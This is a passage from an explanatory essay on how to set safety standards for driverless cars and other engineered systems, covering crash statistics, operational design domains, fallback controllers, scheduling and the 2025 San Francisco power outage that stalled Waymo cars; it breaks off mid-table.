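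The second figure depends on judgement, because the IIHS researchers decided which incidents a reasonable person would have reported. They kept 22% of 736 crashes from all companies, and only 64 of those involved a Waymo car driving itself with nobody at the wheel. The results ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for the rest of the industry.

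A sceptic might also object that "human drivers" include drunk people and people in old cars, which makes them too easy a benchmark. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims that partly answers this objection. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, and it is still under peer review. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's rate of bodily injury claims was 92% lower than that of drivers in general and 90% lower than that of drivers of the newest cars. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be harder, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

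On this evidence, Waymo's cars perform much better on average on city streets than the people who drive there. The average covers only the conditions in which the cars have been running. It includes almost no snow and leaves out freeways, where California barred the cars in November 2026. Waymo has also not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. Before each release, the company decides whether the cars are safe enough by using a safety case rather than this comparison. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is not unreasonable.

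### The cost of waiting

If a driverless car is safer than the drivers it replaces, keeping it off the road hurts people too. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, modelled the effects of such a delay in 2017. According to Waymo's summary, RAND found that releasing cars that crash only slightly less than people do could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some region. Suppose also that self-driving cars that are 10% safer could take over all the driving today, and that cars that are 90% safer will arrive in ten years whatever anyone does in the meantime. Using the 10% safer cars until then would save 100 lives a year, or 1,000 in all.

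The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that the better cars will arrive at the same time "whatever anyone does in the meantime". If early use gives engineers data that help them finish the better cars sooner, the gain is larger. But a terrible early crash could turn the public against the technology and delay the better cars. Even if the first kind stayed on the road, each year of delay would mean 800 more deaths, and fifteen months of delay would cancel the whole gain. So someone who accepts RAND's reasoning could still favour waiting if they expect a backlash.

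In 2017 the safety of the cars was an assumption in a model, but now it can be estimated from their driving record. When its cars were driving a little over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days, so stopping them for a year would have led to about 45 more such crashes. Waymo assumed that every mile its cars drove replaced a mile driven by an average person, which is too generous, since some passengers would have taken a bus and the cars also drive empty between rides. But Waymo's injury-crash rate is 18% of the human rate, so as a rough guide, the service reduces injuries overall if every 100 miles it drives replace more than 18 miles of human driving.

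Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, thinks that human drivers are a reasonable starting point but that robotaxis will need to meet a much higher standard. In an interview for *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026), he pointed out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so a record built up over years may not describe the cars now on the road. He also said that a service that wants to expand has "gotta be magnitudes safer".

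The corrected dike formula gives some support to that last demand. Fixing a software fault costs roughly the same for a thousand cars as for a million, but in the larger fleet the fix prevents a thousand times as much harm. The acceptable failure rate should therefore fall as the fleet grows, just as the acceptable flood probability falls as a country gets richer. This is a good reason to demand steady improvement from a growing company, but a weak one for taking cars off the road when they are already safer than the people who would drive instead.

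### When the probabilities are guesses

Cost-benefit calculations require probabilities, and for rare events analysts have to extrapolate them. Van Dantzig's tide records went back only to 1888, but the commission's answer for South Holland concerned a flood expected about once in 125,000 years. He also noticed that the highest recorded floods tended to lie above the line he was extending, which suggests that extreme floods are more likely than the formula implies.

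Driverless cars pose a further problem because nobody knows how much another million dollars of training would reduce their failures in fog. With dikes, engineers know roughly by what proportion each extra metre cuts the chance of a flood. Without a similar estimate for cars, a developer can't find the point at which more safety stops being worth its price.

Van Dantzig, the founder of risk-based flood protection, gave each uncertain constant the worst value that specialists considered realistic. The best dike height on those assumptions was 6.73 metres. He thought it rather too pessimistic to assume the worst for every constant at once, and judged about 6 metres sufficiently safe. His method therefore still included worst-case reasoning, which he applied to the constants in his formula rather than to the sea.

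Supporters can add that a fixed design basis also has some probability of being exceeded, whether or not anyone estimates it. For American dams built to "the worst case", that probability varies about a thousandfold, and not estimating it hides which dams are weaker.

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, concluded that the two methods complement each other. They found probabilistic analysis particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging how much a safety measure helps. In most applications, however, uncertainty is too great for it to provide an objective probability of failure. Engineers still need safety factors for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

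The division of labour makes sense, because ranking options takes less knowledge than certifying one. Suppose an analyst's estimates of failures in fog are all ten times too low. The better of two fog sensors would still rank first, but the same error could make a car appear to meet a safety limit when its actual failure rate is ten times that limit.

European building codes already combine the two methods. *Structural Safety Criteria*, a lecture by Köhler (2025) at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains how a target probability of failure can be turned into a safety factor. In his example, a bar has to carry an average load of 1 kilonewton, which varies by about a third, and its material has an average strength of 1 kilonewton per square millimetre, which varies by a tenth. To keep the chance of failure near 1 in 14,000, the bar needs a cross-section of about 2.6 square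 millimetres, which makes its average strength about 2.6 times the average load. In everyday practice, designers apply factors from the code and never calculate a probability. Köhler cautions that the target holds only relative to the simplified models behind it.

Designing to an accepted level of risk provides a way to decide how big a margin should be, which Hansson's lifeboat argument lacked. A regulator could start from an accepted injury rate, calculate how far beyond its stopping distance a car must be able to detect people in fog, and have inspectors check only that distance. The margin still wouldn't protect a person whom the detector fails to recognise at any range. Aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures would help there by requiring a second detector, provided that it doesn't miss the same people.

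## The case for limiting where the system may operate

People who favour limiting where a system may operate ask designers to state the conditions in which it will work, show that it withstands the hardest of them, and keep it out of all others. Their argument starts from the difference between a taxi, which can stay in its depot during a storm, and a dam, which can't be moved and so has to hold whatever storm arrives. As long as the taxi never drives in a blizzard, nobody has to work out how bad a blizzard could get.

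Parking the vehicle in the worked example during its severe hours would prevent ten of its eleven failures per million hours and reduce its availability by 1%. Few engineering changes have so small a drawback. But someone has to recognise the severe hours. If the operator misses one in ten, the vehicle still drives 1,000 severe hours per million and has about one failure in them, which raises the remaining failures from one to two.

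### What a design domain contains

The usual definition of an ODD comes from J3016, which also sets out the levels of driving automation and is published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. It defines an ODD as the conditions in which a driving system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function", including limits on weather, place and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. This definition covers only what the designers intended, so a regulator who wants evidence that the system is safe in those conditions, or wants to ban its use outside them, has to impose those requirements separately.

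Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, adopted this definition for BSI, the British standards body, and sorted the conditions into three groups:

- Scenery is whatever doesn't move, such as road types, lanes, junctions, tunnels, roadworks and the road surface.
- Environmental conditions are weather, fog, dust and light, plus any phone or satellite signals that the vehicle needs.
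- Dynamic elements are other traffic, pedestrians and animals, along with the vehicle's own speed.

*Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34503, 2023) follows the same scheme. It is mainly for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 cars, which need no one to take over while they stay inside their ODD. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere, so its ODD would have no limits.

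Khastgir's specification gives units for many of these conditions. Developers state rainfall in millimetres per hour, along with the period and area over which they averaged it, because rain on the car can be much heavier than the district average. They give both average and gust wind speeds. For an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, the ODD allowed wind up to 15 metres per second, rain up to 10 millimetres per hour, light snow and shallow standing water, but excluded ice, floods and potholes.

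An ODD for a driverless city taxi might look like this (the limits are invented):

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Roads | Mapped streets inside the city boundary with a speed limit of 50 km/h or less; no roadworks or tunnels |
| Surface | Dry or wet; no ice, snow or flooding |
| Rain | Up to 7.6 mm an hour, averaged over one minute |
| Wind | Gusts up to 17 metres per second |
| Fog | Visibility of at least 200 metres |
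| Light | Daylight, or night with working street lights |
| Traffic | Pedestrians, cyclists and animals allowed; nobody directing traffic by hand |
| Speed | Up to 50 km/h, or 30 km/h when rain exceeds 2.5 mm an hour |

The last line makes one limit depend on another. Khastgir gives the similar example of a car that may drive at 70 mph on a dry road and 40 mph in rain, and warns that a yes-or-no checklist can miss such links. Developers should also consider combinations, such as heavy rain with strong wind.

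With a list like this, engineers know the worst case. They have to show that the taxi can stop for a pedestrian at night, on a wet road, in gusts of 17 metres per second and with 200 metres of visibility. They don't have to show that it can stop in fog that cuts visibility to 50 metres.

Under Khastgir's rules, vague wording makes an operational design domain (ODD) more demanding. If a developer writes only "rain", the car has to handle every kind of rain, including cloudbursts, because all the sub-categories apply. This gives companies a reason to be specific about what their cars can't do.

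### Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot

Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams, had one of the narrowest operating domains of any automated driving product on sale. Germany's vehicle authority first approved it in 2021, with a cap of 60 km/h, on the basis of UN technical requirements, according to DW's *Germany green lights Mercedes-Benz's hands-free design*. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the manufacturer to declare the system's top speed and its sensors' forward detection range, which must be at least 46 metres for 60 km/h. The manufacturer must also describe what the system does when bad weather shortens that range.

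The Mercedes-Benz owner's manual limits that version of Drive Pilot to speeds up to 60 km/h, on motorways that have at least two lanes and a separate carriageway for each direction, and only behind a suitable vehicle. The system is unavailable in tunnels and roadworks, on stretches without lane markings, and when darkness, cold, rain or snow prevents its use. A roof luggage rack also disables it. It hands control back to the driver if an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren on, or if the camera can't see the driver's eyes.

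In June 2023, California issued a permit that allowed the system to run only on certain highways, in daylight and at up to 40 mph (California DMV, 2023). The permit excluded construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. California requires every applicant to identify its operational design domain (ODD) and describe common conditions in which its vehicles can't operate.

Mercedes then widened the domain in December 2024, when it won German approval for 95 km/h, which made the system usable in flowing traffic. According to Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024), the system could be used on all 13,191 km of autobahn "under certain conditions". Those conditions were still strict. TÜV Rheinland, which ran the approval tests, reported in *Mercedes-Benz receives approval for highly automated driving up to 95 km/h* (2024) that the car had to be in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle,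 with the temperature above 4 °C. Carscoops reported that the American version stayed at its old speed. A June 2025 update to 114 cars, described in Mercedes-Benz USA's *DRIVE PILOT Software Update* (2025), made the American version available in some construction zones.

In January 2026 Mercedes dropped the system from the new version of its S-Class. In Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, company spokesperson Tobias Mueller says Mercedes didn't want to offer something without much benefit to customers. BMW soon removed its own Level 3 option from the 7 Series because of limited customer benefit and weak demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. S&P Global (2026) cites limited usefulness and regular deactivation, in systems that cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000.

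WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is still developing a Level 3 system, for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), and is testing a driverless taxi in Abu Dhabi. Meanwhile it is selling a Level 2 system, which drives from one address to another while the driver watches the road. In November 2026, Bierenkoven wrote in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that selected Californian owners would get early access in December and the rest of the US would get access in spring 2027.

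None of this suggests that Drive Pilot was dangerous. It struggled mainly because owners could use it for too little of their driving time, though expensive sensors and state-by-state American rules added to the problem. Its replacement works in far more places because the driver always stays responsible. A rule that accepts only narrow domains could therefore push carmakers towards supervised systems, which the rule's supporters probably don't want. But Waymo's taxis, which have driven in almost no snow, show that a limited domain can still be big enough to sell.

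### How restrictions add up

Each limit on a list like Drive Pilot's can look mild. The figures below are invented, for someone who drives 100 hours a year on motorways.

| Requirement | Share of hours that meet it | Share left after multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 70% | 70% |
| No rain or snow | 85% | 60% |
| Above 4 °C | 80% | 48% |
| No roadworks or tunnel | 90% | 43% |
| Slow traffic with a vehicle ahead | 30% | 13% |

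Each of the first four requirements rules out at most 30% of the hours, but together they rule out 57%. Adding the traffic requirement leaves 13 hours a year.

Multiplying is correct only if the conditions are independent, and on real roads they aren't. Cold hours, for example, are often dark. If 15 of the 20 cold hours fall at night, adding the temperature limit to the daylight limit removes only five more hours. Together the two limits leave 65 hours, while multiplying gives 56.

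Multiplying the percentages can also overestimate the usable hours. This driver can use the system only in slow traffic, and roadworks cause traffic jams. Multiplying 30% by 90% gives 27 usable hours out of 100. But if traffic is slow in eight of the ten hours with roadworks or tunnels, the driver can't use the system in those eight, which leaves 22 of the 30 slow hours.

Without information on how the conditions overlap, the individual shares only give bounds. Availability can't be higher than the smallest share or lower than 100% minus the sum of the excluded shares. For the first four requirements, that means between 25% and 70%. With slow traffic added, the range is 0 to 30%. To get an actual figure, a developer has to use weather and traffic records to count the hours when every requirement holds at once.

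The effect of outages also depends on whether they are correlated across a fleet. A taxi service with 95% availability might have one car in twenty out of service at any time, which few passengers would notice. Or it might shut down completely for 18 snowy days a year, when people may need a ride most.

### A separate domain for the learned component

Anything Drive Pilot's sensors and software couldn't handle became a limit on the whole product. Aircraft engineers try to avoid this by giving the part that contains machine learning its own domain. In guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, the operational domain applies to the whole system, and engineers then define a separate operational design domain (ODD) for the machine-learning part.

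In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) explain the idea with a flight envelope, the combinations of speed and altitude at which an aircraft may fly. In their example, engineers want a learned component to help during take-off. They give it an operational design domain of Mach 0 to 0.4 (up to 40% of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. But they have too little data from take-offs below sea level to train a model, so they restrict the model itself to sea level and above.

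An aircraft can still take off from an airport below sea level, such as Amsterdam's, even if the model may not be used there. The component that contains the model also contains ordinary software, which can check the altitude and keep the model out of use. Something else then has to do the model's job, and the aircraft as a whole keeps its full operating domain.

That solution is harder to copy in a car. If a learned model can't recognise pedestrians in fog, there is no conventional program to fall back on that can do it better. Unless the developer adds a different sensor, the car can handle only the conditions the model can handle.

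The same example shows how a written limit can be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft, or they missed a requirement and will discover in service that the real upper limit is Mach 0.5.

European aviation rules on this are unfinished. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA had opened a consultation on detailed AI specifications in November 2025, and that a second proposal, due in 2026, would add them to the rules for particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described the latest issue of its guidance as "proposed". The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft was also still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave a target date of 31 December 2026. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework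 for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 paper, finds that EASA offers only limited guidance on how to derive a component's domain from the system's.

### Working out the limits from data

Experts usually write an operational design domain (ODD) early in development, before anyone knows much about how the operating conditions interact. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) tried to derive one from records of operation instead.

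Their method treats each recorded state, such as a particular combination of speeds and distances, as an anchor point. A new state gets a score from every anchor: 1 if it matches the anchor exactly, and less the further away it is. The method then combines the scores:

total = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ)

A state that scores 0.6 from one anchor, 0.5 from another and nothing from the rest gets a combined score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The state belongs to the ODD if its combined score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers hold back some of the records and choose a value that wrongly excludes about 10% of them. If they also have examples of states that the ODD must exclude, the program reduces the influence of nearby anchors until each of those states scores below a ceiling.

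The researchers tested the method on simplified versions of an aircraft collision avoidance system whose correct operational design domain (ODD) they already knew. They used 622,110 anchor points for the part that handles climbing and descending and 385,925 for the part that handles turning, then generated a million new states for each. More than 99% of the states the method accepted were inside the correct ODD. Accepting every state would have given 79% for climbing and descending and 74% for turning. But the method accepted only 59% of the valid states for climbing and descending, and 46% for turning.

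The loss of half of the valid states probably overstates the effect on availability, because the researchers spread half of the test states evenly over a range slightly wider than the ODD. Many of those states were combinations that do not appear in the records. For states like the recorded ones, the expected loss is the 10% that the threshold allows.

The method also did much better than a convex hull, which is the tightest boundary around the data without dents, like a rubber band stretched around pins. A convex hull includes any hole in the middle of the data. When the researchers removed a forbidden region from the data, the hull still accepted 55% of test points from that region. The new method accepted 4%, or about 0.6% once it had examples of forbidden states. A list of separate limits on speed, rain and so on has the same weakness as the hull, because it accepts every combination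 of values within the limits.

This is good evidence that a program can identify the limits of past experience. Christensen and colleagues are clear that past experience is different from safety, since the ODD would include a dangerous manoeuvre that pilots often performed without harm and exclude a safe one that nobody tried. They also didn't test what happens when operations change after the data are collected. They want developers to use the result alongside expert judgement, as one piece of evidence in a safety case.

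### Conditions that nobody listed

A person still has to choose what to record. If the records contain speed and altitude but nothing about ice on the wings, an iced-up aircraft looks the same in them as a clean one. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for such data, which fall inside the ODD as written but would fall outside it if the designers had included the missing parameter.

Ryan and McDermid made a more radical criticism in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024). People describe driving conditions in terms of rain, fog and road type, but a neural network receives arrays of numbers, and the things that confuse it may not correspond to anything on a human list. In one of their examples, a detector labelled a painting on the side of a building as a bus. That could happen on a dry, bright afternoon that satisfies every limit in the sample ODD.

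Their other example is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and lost track of the person's path. Ryan and McDermid think that longer lists and more training data will at best "plug a few more holes", and may give developers false confidence.

They would rather probe the trained model to find where it fails, then build monitors and other safeguards for those failures. They admit they don't know how feasible this is. Each round of retraining could also change where the model fails.

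The weather tests by Li and colleagues are a small step in that direction. One detector passed in about six times as many settings as another, so an ODD copied from one to the other would be badly wrong. But the tests varied only weather and light, which everyone already knew to consider, and would never have revealed the painted bus.

Ryan and McDermid are right that a car isn't safe just because every listed limit holds. Their argument is a weaker reason to do without limits, because ice is still dangerous even when there are other hazards. The Tempe crash shows that limits can't remove every hazard. No useful city ODD could exclude people pushing bicycles across the road, so the car has to be able to recognise them, and developers have to show that it can before they put it in traffic.

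### Who takes over at the edge

A restriction also doesn't eliminate the hard conditions. Somebody may still have to drive in them, and critics of narrow domains worry about who that will be.

When Drive Pilot reaches its limits, for example because it starts to rain, the person in the driver's seat has to take over. Until then, that person may have been watching a film. According to Mercedes-Benz's *DRIVE PILOT* page for American customers, the driver has up to ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop in its lane. The California Highway Patrol tells its officers that this person is a "fallback-ready user" and doesn't count as a driver while the system is on. The system therefore does the easy driving and leaves harder conditions to someone who may not have been paying attention.

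A car covers about 167 metres in ten seconds at 60 km/h, and 264 at 95 km/h. If a sudden downpour triggers a request for help, the system has to drive that whole distance in the downpour, and then perhaps stop in it. It therefore has to handle somewhat more than its ODD includes, at least briefly. Tunnels are easier, because they are on the map and the request can go out well before the car reaches one.

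Supporters of restrictions can correctly answer that the driver would have had to drive through the rain anyway. The extra danger therefore comes from the handover itself, so the number of handovers matters as well as the total time the system is available. A driver who uses Drive Pilot for 20 minutes of a commute takes over once if it runs in one stretch, but five times if it runs in five four-minute stretches. It may be safer to give up a few of the shorter stretches in exchange for a simpler operating domain.

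A driverless taxi service that shuts down in fog avoids the handover but still shifts risk to other people, because some of its passengers will drive instead of staying at home. In the worked example, the taxi would have failed ten times in its 10,000 severe hours. If people drove all those hours instead and failed once per 5,000 hours, there would be two failures, and shutting down would have been the right decision. If they failed once per 500 hours, there would be twenty. The taxi company's safety record would look equally good in both cases, because the failures would happen in other people's cars.

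## The case for planning to recover when limits are exceeded

A rule that keeps taxis parked during fog works only if the company knows about the fog before the cars leave. If fog comes in while a hundred of them are carrying passengers, the rule has failed, and safety depends on what the cars do next. Resilience engineers think designers should expect such failures and judge a design by how it fails and recovers as well as by what it withstands.

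### Judging a design by how it fails

Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, argues that every system has limits, because its resources are finite, and meets events that exceed them. Woods calls a system brittle if its performance collapses at that point. The opposite is "graceful extensibility", the ability to stretch. A hospital emergency department does this after a mass-casualty event by finding extra resources and changing its priorities. Erik Hollnagel, another leading figure in the field, defines resilience as the ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance so that required work continues in both expected and unexpected conditions. ARPANSA, Australia's radiation safety agency, uses Hollnagel's definition.

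Suppose two driverless taxis must work in rain of up to 10 mm an hour, and both pass a test at that level. At 12 mm an hour, one loses track of its lane at full speed, while the other has already slowed to 20 km/h and is heading for a place to park. The test at 10 mm an hour doesn't show this difference, and if heavier rain is rare, average performance barely shows it either.

The claim that every baseline will one day be exceeded is too strong for a single site. If a flood above the design level has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, a plant that runs for 50 years has about a 0.5% chance of having one. But a country with thousands of sites should expect some such floods, as with American dams, and nobody knows in advance which sites will need a recovery plan. Woods adds that the people in charge usually overestimate what their systems can withstand, so the true odds may be worse. The evidence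 is case studies, including hospitals and the Columbia space shuttle accident, which show that such overconfidence happens but not how common it is.

### Portable equipment at US reactors

The US nuclear industry adopted a version of this approach after the 2011 tsunami overwhelmed the defences at Fukushima Daiichi. In March 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to prepare for natural events beyond their design basis. Nuclear Engineering International describes a three-phase plan in which operators first cool the reactor with installed equipment, then bring in portable equipment stored on site, and finally rely on supplies from elsewhere for as long as necessary.

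The NRC later wrote these requirements into its general regulations. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues final rule on Fukushima lessons* (2019), plants must be able to cool the core and the used fuel even after an event disables all normal and emergency power and the usual means of removing heat. The rule assumes that power and normal cooling have already been lost, so the plan doesn't depend on anyone having predicted the wave height correctly.

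Planning to recover depends on the recovery equipment surviving. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Safety inFLEXibility* discusses an accident at the Arkansas Nuclear One plant, where a dropped load broke pipes and water leaked through openings that should not have been in the flood barriers. Workers then found dozens more faults in the plant's flood protection. A real flood could have kept them from reaching the connection points for the portable equipment, or submerged the machines that equipment was supposed to power.

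To illustrate with invented figures, if a flood gets past the barriers once in 10,000 years and the recovery plan fails one time in ten for unrelated reasons, the reactor loses cooling once in 100,000 years. If the same flood disables the recovery plan nine times in ten, the reactor loses cooling about once in 11,000 years, and the portable equipment adds almost no protection. So a recovery plan needs its own design basis, preferably one that isn't exceeded whenever the first is.

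### Handing control to a simpler program

The Simplex architecture builds recovery into control software by pairing a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, safe one that engineers can. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes these two controllers and a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether conditions or outputs are still acceptable and selects which controller is in charge. Engineers originally wanted a safe way to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *GURU* (2026) credits the architecture to Sha (2001) and mentions later uses in aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

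The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still succeed. The car in the fog example needs 32 metres to brake to a stop from 16 metres per second. Suppose its safe controller can only brake and its monitor checks ten times a second. Before leaving the learned controller in charge until the next check, the monitor has to allow for the worst that controller could do, say accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. In that tenth of a second the car would cover 1.6 metres and reach 16.3 metres per second, and braking from that speed takes 33.2 metres. The monitor therefore has to switch whenever it measures less than about 34.8 metres of clear road.

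If the safe controller took over only at 30 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at 4 metres per second even with perfect braking.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller only has to keep the system safe, or make it safe again, within stated limits. It doesn't need to navigate a city. Engineers can therefore design a small program they understand for the worst case, and choose the large learned controller for its average performance. This compromise is attractive, but the guarantee holds only if the measured 34.8 metres are actually clear. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, nothing triggers the monitor to switch to the safe controller.

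The backup also has to be different from the program it replaces. *GURU* reports that the main worry about simultaneous failure in nuclear control systems is a software fault shared by identical copies, and that the established defence is to use different designs. Running the same pedestrian detector on a second computer protects against a broken computer but not a flaw in the detector.

A cautious monitor will sometimes brake unnecessarily. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes one variant, Neural Simplex, that passes some information from the safe controller to the complex one to reduce needless switches between the two.

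### Dropping the less important work

Mixed-criticality scheduling applies a similar idea to a processor that runs several tasks. The scheduler allots time based on the tasks' usual run times, and if an important task overruns, it drops the less important ones.

Suppose that every 10 milliseconds a car's processor must finish a control task, which steers and brakes, and should also update a map of the surroundings if there is time. The control task usually takes 2 milliseconds but can take up to 6. The map update takes 5.

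| Plan | Control task | Map task | Total | Fits in 10 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve the worst case for control | 6 ms | 5 ms | 11 ms | No |
| Two modes: normal | 2 ms | 5 ms | 7 ms | Yes |
| Two modes: after an overrun | 6 ms | Dropped | 6 ms | Yes |

An engineer who reserves time for the worst case has to leave out the map task or buy a faster processor. Without the map task, the processor would typically be idle for 8 of every 10 milliseconds. With two modes, the same processor can run both tasks nearly all the time. *Multi-Rate Fluid Scheduling of Mixed-Criticality Systems on Multiprocessors* (2020) describes the standard scheme, in which all tasks are guaranteed to meet their deadlines in normal mode, but only the critical tasks keep that guarantee after an overrun.

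In a bad cycle, the control task starts first and uses its 2 milliseconds without finishing. The processor immediately changes mode and drops the map update, and the control task finishes by 6 milliseconds. The processor is then idle. *Efficient Schedulability Test for Dynamic-Priority Scheduling of Mixed-Criticality Real-Time Systems* (2020) uses the common assumption that an idle processor returns to normal mode, so the map task runs again in the next cycle. If one cycle in a thousand overruns, the car misses one map update about every ten seconds.

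The order of the tasks matters. If the map task ran first, the control task would start at 5 milliseconds, use up its normal allowance at 7 and finish at 11, a millisecond late. *Extending Rely-Guarantee thinking to handle Real-Time Scheduling* (2023), which traces the method to Vestal (2007), warns more generally that it does not help to notice just before the deadline that a less critical task has used up the time.

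The system also doesn't have to drop the map update completely. *EDF-VD Scheduling of Mixed-Criticality Systems with Degraded Quality Guarantees* (2016) describes a scheduling method that keeps less critical tasks running in a shortened form. In the example, a rough map update that took 4 milliseconds would fit even in the worst cycle.

This method still needs a credible worst case for the control task, but it limits worst-case design to the work that can't wait. It also assumes that overruns are brief. If a crowded junction slowed the control task for a whole minute, the car would miss 6,000 map updates in a place where an old map is dangerous.

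### Whether a stopped car is safe

For a driverless car, the simple backup is usually to stop. When a car can't continue, regulations require it to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which should bring it to a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as standing on the hard shoulder. Kröger and Brettin (2026) stress in *Automated vehicles* that this state isn't necessarily safe, only the least risky one available. They list nearly 30 reasons why a car might have to stop, including sudden ice, a lost radio link and unforeseen combinations of events.

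They also find that European and American rules contain very little about what should happen after the stop. One international standard requires a person to be involved before the car starts again. That person, who may be looking after several cars from a control centre, has to work out from camera images what went wrong and whether the problem remains.

A stop can hurt someone directly. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit the pedestrian and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres. Pulling over is normally a good fallback, but the software had not recognised that a person was under the car. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings should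 not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

More often, a stopped car is in the way. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In Austin in 2026, a driverless car stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance crew. During a storm in the same city in 2024, several cars pulled over because of the weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. The collection doesn't count the stops that prevented a crash, so it can't show that stopping does more harm than good. But it does show that a car can follow its fallback procedure correctly and still endanger other people.

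### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The utility company said the main outage began at 1:09 pm, and Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that it peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes the software also sends a request to a human remote assistance agent to check that it is safe to proceed, and the car waits for the answer. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's first account of the day's events, explains that Waymo introduced these checks out of caution in its early years. They had worked in smaller outages.

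They also worked for the first few hours of this one, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level. Waymo (2026) says in a filing to California's utilities regulator that answers slowed and some cars stayed where they were, at junctions where traffic was already in disorder.

Michele Riva, a passenger interviewed in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025), said the car had kept going through quieter streets. It stopped in front of a busy, unlit junction a minute from the end of the trip. The passenger support line was also overloaded, so Riva got out after a few minutes and walked.

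Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive at 5:46 pm that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reproduces the messages, which continued for three hours. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm and directed its cars to park or return to their depots in waves. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

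According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, or about two per car. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The local transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. It also says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had started it all. (SFCTA writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars.)

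The reported harm was delay to other people, which crash rates don't measure. A longer delay to the ambulance would not have changed Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes.

Several experts first suspected that the cars had lost their phone connection. Waymo attributes the trouble to the backlog, which fits the timing because the trouble began hours after the power went out. Philip Koopman, who studies driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former federal road safety adviser, said "This is not an edge case", since California often loses power.

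### A help desk sized for ordinary days

A help desk with plenty of spare capacity can still fail this badly. Suppose a company has 800 cars and each needs help once every four hours, which makes about 3.3 requests a minute. Each request takes an agent one minute, so the ten agents on duty can answer ten a minute. That gives the company a safety factor of 3, and cars rarely wait.

Then the traffic lights go out, and each car needs help once every 20 minutes of driving. Requests jump to 40 a minute. The agents still answer only ten, so the queue at first grows by 30 cars a minute, and after ten minutes about 240 cars are stopped and waiting.

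The queue's growth slows because a car waiting in it isn't driving and sends no new requests. The queue stops growing when only 200 cars are still driving and ten join it each minute. The other 600 are stuck for about an hour each.

| During the power cut | Cars standing still | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|
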